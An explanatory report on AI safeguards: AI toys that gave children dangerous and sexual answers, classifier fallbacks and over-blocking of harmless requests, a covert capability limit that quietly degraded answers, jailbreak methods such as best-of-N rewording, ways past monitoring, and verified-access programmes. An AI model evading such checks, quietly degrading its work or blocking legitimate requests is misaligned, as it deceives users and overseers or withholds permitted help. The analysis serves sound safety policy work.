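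Companies' terms of service can also hinder testing. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, complained about this in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Testers usually have to pose as teenagers to check the safeguards for teenagers, but the companion app Character.AI prohibited users from misrepresenting their affiliation or evading technical measures. Meta's AI terms prohibited overriding safety filters, but testers have to try this to find out whether the filters work.

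### AI toys

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Kumma told testers how to find and light matches, and OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that it also talked in depth about sex. The testers conceded that a child would be unlikely to mention the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as an adult would, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). They were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit ideas of its own.

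OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that it bans all API customers from endangering or sexualising minors, and that it monitors and enforces the ban. But it seems to have needed a consumer group to find this violation. One likely reason is that a conversation about matches or adult sexual tastes looks unremarkable if the monitoring system has no data showing that it comes from a teddy bear.

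FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit, Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported. By December, its Kumma bear was back on sale. PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a press report that month. So FoloToy could fix the worst answers within weeks, and presumably could have done so before selling the bear. The terms of OpenAI's suspension are not public.

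OpenAI may not know which toys use its models. The toy company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. OpenAI told the technology site Ars Technica in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. Alilo may have bought access through another company or misdescribed its product. In either case, OpenAI could not simply close an account in Alilo's name.

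In March 2026 PIRG reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had asked its testers "no substantive vetting questions" when they signed up as operators, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. The testers needed only an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then made chatbots that imitated a children's teddy bear on three companies' platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Anthropic's was one of the three, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an NBC News story. Anthropic permits products for minors if they have safeguards, so this wasn't necessarily a breach. Google's terms barred products for minors, but the company did nothing at sign-up to find out whether PIRG was building one.

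In tests published in January 2026, Common Sense Media used accounts set to ages 6 to 13 on three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Carley (2026) reported in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the responses were unsuitable for children. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Bondu told a tester where to find unsafe objects and chemicals at home. The toy advised asking a grown-up first but did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

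PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026. Two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the same Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the two toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

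Groups that campaign against the products chose these small samples, and the testers were trying to get bad answers, so the results can't be used to estimate how often children hear something harmful. They do show that toys with serious faults were on sale a year after the Kumma affair gave every company in the business reason to check. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have since moved to withdraw two of the tested toys, and California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). Consumer advocates want other states to ban such toys, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports.

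### Do operators know their users better?

OpenAI and Anthropic defend this division of labour in nearly the same words. OpenAI calls operators "best positioned" to understand the risks of their products, and Anthropic calls them "best situated" to understand how users will interact with those products. The argument has considerable merit. A toymaker knows that its customers are small children, while the AI developer sees only text. If OpenAI applied its teenage settings to the whole API, it would hamper hospitals and content moderators. Identifying each operator's users itself would require OpenAI to collect far more data about children.

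But knowing who the users are only helps if the operator acts on it. FoloToy was selling a teddy bear, so it knew to expect children. Snapchat already had its users' dates of birth when it launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, in February 2023. The following month, a *Washington Post* columnist told My AI that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Snap did not announce until April that the chatbot would take users' recorded ages into account.

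Operators also know less than the developer about how the model fails. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is the weakness PIRG found in toys. A small toy company that tested its bear with only 20 short questions might miss this weakness and conclude that the bear was safe. When OpenAI released its teen policies, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had advised on them, said that operators are often "starting from scratch".

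It would be sensible for the operator, which understands the audience, to state who the product is for, and for the developer, which understands the model, to set the defaults accordingly. An operator that declared a product for under-13s could get strict filters and have to justify turning them off. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) proposed a similar approach for all operators, with safety tools on by default. Of the six developers it reviewed at the time, only Microsoft examined and approved requests to weaken its monitoring.

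The same think tank wanted users to be able to report bad answers to the developer as well as the operator. Reports about My AI went to Snapchat, which had no duty to pass them to OpenAI. A parent whose child's toy gives a bad answer may not know which developer to contact, because Anthropic, for example, lets operators withhold the name of the model.

Declaring an audience would deal with carelessness, which looks like a more common problem among toymakers than malice. A company could still lie about its audience, but that would give the developer a clear reason to close its account.

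### Harm that nobody went looking for

When a five-year-old talks to a toy bear, a toymaker has chosen the model and written its instructions, and an adult has bought the toy. The child did not seek out a model with looser safeguards, so making ChatGPT stricter does not drive the child to the bear. It doesn't make the bear safer either. Changes to the bear itself do reduce the danger, as the repairs to Kumma did.

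The same is true of many lonely or distressed adults. When they download a companion app, its operator decides whether it shows a helpline, suggests a break, or tries to keep them talking. Operators can have a commercial reason to keep them talking. Two of the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), and Common Sense Media (2026) concluded that toymakers deliberately design toys to create emotional attachment. A general ban on harmful content would not prevent this, because a toy that urges a child to stay can do so without saying anything explicit or dangerous.

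California law has required some of the missing protections since January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These duties fall on the company that runs the product, whichever model it uses.

A toymaker that loses its OpenAI account can escape OpenAI's rules by moving to another company's API or running an open-weight model on its own servers. The child would notice only that the toy sounded a little different.

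## One model offered with two levels of safeguards

Some developers now offer the same model, or nearly the same one, with strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the general public and looser ones for verified customers. Anthropic does this by running one model with or without certain classifiers. OpenAI trains a second version of a model to refuse less.

Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, differ only in their safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic can remove the classifiers for one subject at a time. At the June 2026 launch, security partners got the model without its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

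OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 further to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted in June that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. GPT-6 Cyber, a later model in the line, scored 61% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the two numbers don't show which model is better at hacking.

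A request can fail because a classifier blocks it or because the model's training leads it to decline. Anthropic's method removes the classifier but leaves the trained refusals in place. In tests described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's less capable models did. That is reassuring, but a professional whose legitimate work looks like an attack may run into the same refusals. OpenAI's method can reduce them through further training.

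### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the programmer with the shop's login page asks Fable to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Fable's classifiers check the request and the answer, as well as files, search results, stored memories and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The programmer could therefore trigger a block by uploading a server log that happens to contain part of somebody else's attack.

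When a classifier flags the request, Anthropic's system stops Fable and runs the request again on a weaker "fallback" model, which is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. In the app, the programmer sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus. The programmer can switch back to Fable, but the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword the message.

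A fallback withholds only the stronger model's extra ability, so an honest user loses less than with a refusal. That extra ability can be considerable. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, less time than many organisations take to install a fix. Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic tested it on offensive tasks with the classifiers set to block, though nobody in that test was trying to get around the classifiers.

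The method needs a weaker model that is safe to fall back on, and such models are getting harder to find. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench without safeguards, above Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. This is probably why flagged security requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 now has its own safeguards, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some requests to it fall back again or get no answer.

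Operators on the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, a blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how an operator can accept the company's recommended substitute model or choose up to three substitutes itself. Someone using a small firm's code-review tool might therefore get an answer from Opus or an error message, depending on whether the firm set up a fallback. Anthropic tells the firm which model answered, but the firm decides whether to tell the user.

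Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the model has produced no output, so that probing the classifiers in bulk is expensive. As of September 2026, it charged for refusals in biology and two other categories where it had measured few false alarms. It did not charge for cybersecurity refusals, which suggests that its cybersecurity classifiers still blocked a fair amount of legitimate work.

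At launch, one safeguard covered requests that could help develop competing AI models. Instead of handing these requests to another model, it made Fable less effective without telling users. Its methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that it had backed down. Anthropic now lists these requests among those that visibly fall back to a weaker model. Users who know that a weaker model has answered can check the work more carefully or complain, but users given a deliberately poor answer without notice may just conclude that their idea was bad.

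### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it expects to be harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Classifiers cannot separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so a developer that wants to miss very few harmful requests has to block some harmless ones that slightly resemble them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

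Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests include exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual-use requests include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign requests include debugging and installing security fixes. At launch, the classifiers were meant to block everything in the first two classes. They also blocked a large fraction of the low-risk class, which Anthropic would mostly have preferred to allow, and some benign requests by mistake.

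The programmer's question about the login page combines a low-risk request, whether the page has a simple, well-known type of flaw, with a high-risk request for code that exploits it. Sending both in one message would probably trigger the fallback, but the programmer could get an answer to the low-risk part by asking it separately.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only on requests close to the classifier's boundary, so the attacker gains little if everything near it is harmless. In June, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that led to a suspension of Fable, and Anthropic says it was of this kind. The researchers used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could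 produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. If the company was right that the jailbreak revealed little, the classifier inconvenienced honest programmers while preventing very little harm. But the government had applied export controls because of the report, so Anthropic had strong reasons to block the technique anyway.

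A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much worse. Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Other outside testers also failed, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test. AISI's progress outweighs the reassurance from the 1,000 hours, since a determined attacker can keep going for much longer than AISI did. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they use one widely.

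Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1 after testing by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies. The scale combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three factors. Anthropic's statement therefore does not rule out jailbreaks that are serious but not critical, and a jailbreak's rating can fall as other companies' models catch up.

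### Changes between June and November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad safeguards and has since narrowed most of them.

| Date in 2026 | How Fable handled sensitive requests |
|---|---|
| 9 June (Fable 5) | Offensive security requests and most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | The new security classifier came into use, with more false alarms in ordinary coding |
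| 7 August | Fable could answer most everyday health and biology questions; virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5 |
| September (Fable 5.1) | Fable could look for software flaws; exploit writing, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models |
| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | Flagged security requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5 |

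The biology safeguards changed the most. In June, a person who asked Fable to explain a blood test could get an answer from Opus instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed this. It rewrote the rules for which content the classifier blocks, spelling out the harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then used those rules to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

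In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but professional biologists gained much less. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the germ it protects against, so a classifier has trouble telling vaccine research from weapons research. Anthropic still doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research.

When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, but in August it had described it as a fall in all biology fallbacks. It also described a 60% drop for cybersecurity in two ways, once as a cut in false positives and once as a cut in all interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the cybersecurity drop came from allowing people to search for flaws, which Anthropic had previously restricted. A classifier can block less because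 it is more accurate or because the company permits more, and a count of interventions doesn't show which.

The June figure of under 5% of sessions is out of date because Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since. The verification programmes are meant for people whose work the safeguards still hinder, and for most others the loss in performance now looks small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a related test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

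### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Even a very good classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose people hold 1,000,000 sessions with a model and the classifiers flag 50,000 of them, or 5%, the upper limit of Anthropic's June figure. Suppose also that 100 of the million sessions are malicious and that the classifiers catch 99 of those. Both of these last numbers are invented for illustration. The malicious share of the flagged sessions is then

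99 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00198, or about 0.2%.

The other 49,901 flagged sessions are harmless, so the classifiers interrupt about 504 harmless sessions for every attacker they stop, even though they miss only one attacker in 100 and let about 95% of harmless sessions through. With ten times as many attackers and the same catch rate, still only about 2% of flagged sessions would be malicious. For half of the flags to be correct in the original example, the classifiers would have to flag only about one harmless session in 10,000, instead of one in 20.

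The provider could shrink the safety margin. Suppose this cuts the number of flagged sessions to 10,000 but lets ten attackers through instead of one. Nearly 40,000 more honest sessions would go uninterrupted, but nine more attackers would succeed. That might be a good trade if the attackers are after minor mischief, but a terrible one if they are trying to build a biological weapon. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked because it thought the possible harm was catastrophic.

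A second level of access can help many honest users without making that trade. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 flagged sessions belong to security professionals and biologists whose work the provider can verify. If they move to a model with looser safeguards, the classifiers on the public model flag 20,000 sessions and still catch the same 99 attackers. The malicious share of flagged sessions rises only to about 0.5%, but the classifiers no longer interrupt 30,000 sessions of useful work. This assumes that no attacker passes the check. Any who did would get help that the public model's classifiers would probably have stopped.

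A better classifier could not entirely replace the second level, because a classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish a penetration tester's request from a thief's. Anthropic writes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It expects Fable to keep blocking high-risk dual-use requests until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

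### Stolen accounts and failed classifiers

Both methods depend on the provider knowing who is using the looser level. A thief who gets into a security firm's Mythos account can use Anthropic's strongest model without its usual cybersecurity classifiers. The biology classifiers should still be on, because Anthropic lifts safeguards by subject, and the model's training should still lead it to refuse many openly criminal requests. Anthropic can close the account or turn its cybersecurity classifiers back on without changing the model.

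A thief who takes over a GPT-5.4-Cyber account gets a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI can still close the account, and any classifiers it runs on the account continue to work. But it cannot restore the missing refusals by changing a setting, so it would have to move the account back to the standard version. A thief therefore probably gains more from a stolen account under OpenAI's method, although the difference depends on how much the extra training reduced refusals and on what other safeguards surround the model.

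The comparison is likely to reverse if a classifier fails on the public product. Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, so a user who gets past its classifiers may be able to use them. Trained refusals are the next barrier, but Anthropic can't make them very strict on exploit writing, because the same weights have to serve penetration testers through Mythos. OpenAI can train its standard model to refuse exploit writing and leave that work to the Cyber version. An attacker who gets past a classifier then still has to persuade the model to comply, though that second barrier is far from reliable.

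Classifiers are easier to repair than trained refusals. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within about three weeks of the June launch, without retraining Fable. To strengthen a trained refusal, a developer has to retrain the large model and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

The number of people who can exploit each failure also matters. A thief with one Mythos password has access until Anthropic or the firm notices. If someone publishes a reliable way past Fable's classifiers, anyone with an ordinary subscription can use it until Anthropic fixes it.

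## How verified access and monitoring work

Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their cybersecurity safeguards for customers who prove who they are and what work they do. In return, both companies usually want some way to monitor how those customers use the model. The proof helps the companies tell a penetration tester from a thief who sends the same request. Monitoring is meant to catch misuse when the proof was false or somebody else has got into the account.

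### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted professionals looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the second scheme with three tiers, all including Mythos. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Red teaming means attacking an organisation's systems, with permission, as a real adversary would.

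| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
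| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None set |

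The first tier is fairly easy to enter. An individual needs a government photo ID, a phone in case a live selfie is required, and a description of their security work. Anyone Anthropic approves can use Mythos, even on a Pro plan, though Pro users pay extra. If the programmer with the login page owns the shop, Defense Access would let them check whether a suspected flaw is real, but work on a client's shop needs a separate approval. Defense Access also covers bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

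For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide proof of recent client work. A company's own team must show that its employer runs a proper security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

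Much of this evidence shows skill rather than honesty. A talented criminal group could find a flaw, report it and get credit for it. But the group would also have to give Anthropic the details of a registered company and the applicant's identity, which makes later abuse easier to trace.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say which agency is involved or whether that agency can veto an applicant. A firm that tests another country's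 power grid would apparently go through the same American review.

Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, but few criminals will do so. Approved users may find permitted work blocked because Anthropic is still reducing false alarms in all three tiers.

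Anthropic enforces some of the security controls through its own software. On its API console, for example, an organisation that exceeds its user cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that other controls, such as background checks, are in place. A careless company could therefore pass the application with weaker security than it claims.

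### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it also asked security teams to express interest in more permissive models, which were available by invitation only. OpenAI added tiers to the program in April. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued for objective criteria and more automation, so that it would not have to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

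By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the chat or offered a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified user of GPT-5.5 got the exploit and a vulnerable demonstration server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, verified GPT-5.5 declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised work, wrote a program to attack the site and tested it on a local server.

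The published request did not show that the user had permission to attack that website. OpenAI relied on its earlier check of the user, its monitoring and the approved uses to keep the attack within permitted limits. An approved tester who typed the wrong address, or wanted to attack a former employer, might get the same help. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

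OpenAI's middle access level resembles Anthropic's Defense Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is closer to Red Team Access. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. OpenAI's May description did not include user caps like Anthropic's, which were 75 and 25.

OpenAI has since released a newer, less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But as OpenAI prepared to launch the more capable Astra in September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A defender who passes an identity check may therefore get looser safeguards on one model but not on a more capable one.

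### Who can get the biology models

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes matching the checks on users to both the danger of a tool and the way people access it. The framework focuses on specialised tools, such as models that design proteins, but the same approach can apply to a general model that is good at biology.

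| Risk level of the tool | Who may use it through an API | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3: medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
| 4: high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

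An "identifiable, legitimate" user might need only a working email address and an affiliation with a relevant institution. To confirm that the user has a reason for access, the developer could check a government ID or hold a video call, then look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those used by companies that make DNA to order. For dangerous sequences, those companies often also require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

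OpenAI's biology checks look roughly like NTI's requirement for a reason to use the tool, but with more focus on the customer's own security. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity and have a research purpose that fits its mission. It must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. If it suspects misuse or a stolen account, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

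That route covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which it offered to qualified US businesses in April. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement that gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons.

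Anthropic built its biology programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. Researchers can now apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's biology access routes are open only to institutions, whereas an individual security researcher can join either company's cybersecurity programme. This difference seems reasonable, because many good bug hunters work alone, while most serious biology takes place in laboratories that already have someone responsible for safety. In the worst case, a mistake in biology would also do much more harm than one in cybersecurity.

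### Why verified customers still need monitoring

A company checks a customer's passport or accreditation when the customer applies, but misuse may start months later. It may also be spread over several conversations, like the car thief's questions about the ignition switch. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a cybersecurity example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software and later about remote access or what security tools can detect. A penetration tester might ask the same questions, but a reviewer who saw the questions together would at least know to look for a client's authorisation.

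Repeated attempts to get past a safeguard are another reason to look at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt slightly, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Suppose each variation has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

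A classifier that stops 99% of these prompts would therefore probably fail to stop an attacker who kept trying, unless the provider noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account first.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so hundreds of blocked requests from one customer would leave a record. An attack made up of requests that each pass the classifier is harder to detect, because the provider has neither a warning nor any text to compare. The provider also cannot recheck earlier traffic after it learns about a new attack technique.

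### How the logs moved to the customer

Business customers could get zero data retention as an exception, with Anthropic's approval. Banks, hospitals and law firms wanted it because they hold other people's confidential information and often have legal duties about who may see it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that exception for its most capable models, including Fable, under its 30-day retention rule.

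By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags potential harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. If the customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

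Anthropic expected customers to dislike the requirement. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the requirement could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for spotting misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them.

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account. The timing suggests that competition mattered, but Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and must have started talking to them well before OpenAI's announcement.

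With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of the customer's stored traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They flag anything they find to the customer, whose staff decide whether it is a real problem. Anthropic does not require review by its own employees. It charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

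In OpenAI's system, the provider has a clearer role after a conversation is flagged. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can then appeal and choose to share the conversation.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which protects honest businesses but would also warn dishonest ones.

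Anthropic's new system was not yet available to Mythos customers in late November. In the meantime, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. They are probably low-risk organisations, since Anthropic chose them for it. But their cybersecurity safeguards are looser than the public's, so they can do more with the model, and Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations that it could search for a slow attack.

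### Stolen logins and resold access

Strict vetting does not stop a thief from logging in as a verified customer. Ordinary multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof, often a short code, but a thief can trick someone into typing both into a fake website. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware key, work only with the real site. Anthropic requires them for the upper two tiers and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on similar protection.

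API keys, the strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords, are a separate risk because programmers sometimes publish them by accident. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works, but a week is still plenty of time for an attack. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access from 15 December.

The caps of 75 and 25 users also help, because they leave fewer logins to steal. Defense Access has no such cap for organisations, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user. Someone who stole an accountant's login at a small security firm would have the same looser safeguards as the firm's testers. Larger organisations on Enterprise plans can restrict access to particular roles, and Anthropic tells them to do so.

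A verified company might also deliberately let outsiders use the model, by selling them access or building a product that passes their requests to it. Anthropic therefore approves members for work on their own systems first and makes them apply again for each service they offer to customers. It currently accepts two kinds of service. In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

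These rules would keep an honest security company from accidentally giving its customers the looser safeguards, but a dishonest one could ignore them and present its customers' requests as its own. Anthropic can remove a company for serving customers without approval, but it has to detect this first. It might notice requests about dozens of unrelated businesses, although a penetration-testing firm with many clients could produce a similar pattern.

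### Access through cloud companies

Many businesses buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the AI developer may know less about them. In April OpenAI warned that access to its permissive models might come with limits on third-party platforms, where it may be less able to see directly who is making a request and why.

Anthropic makes cloud customers link their cloud accounts to a verified Anthropic account. On Google's Agent Platform, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Third-party coding tools can offer the lower two tiers if their users enrol with Anthropic, but they cannot offer Specialized Access.

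Amazon Bedrock cannot yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrives, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention, which lets them avoid review. Oddly, this excludes customers who would accept review but have no exemption. Anthropic presumably considers exempt customers less likely to misuse the model, but the rule also results from the limits of Amazon's system.

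### Customers who investigate their own staff

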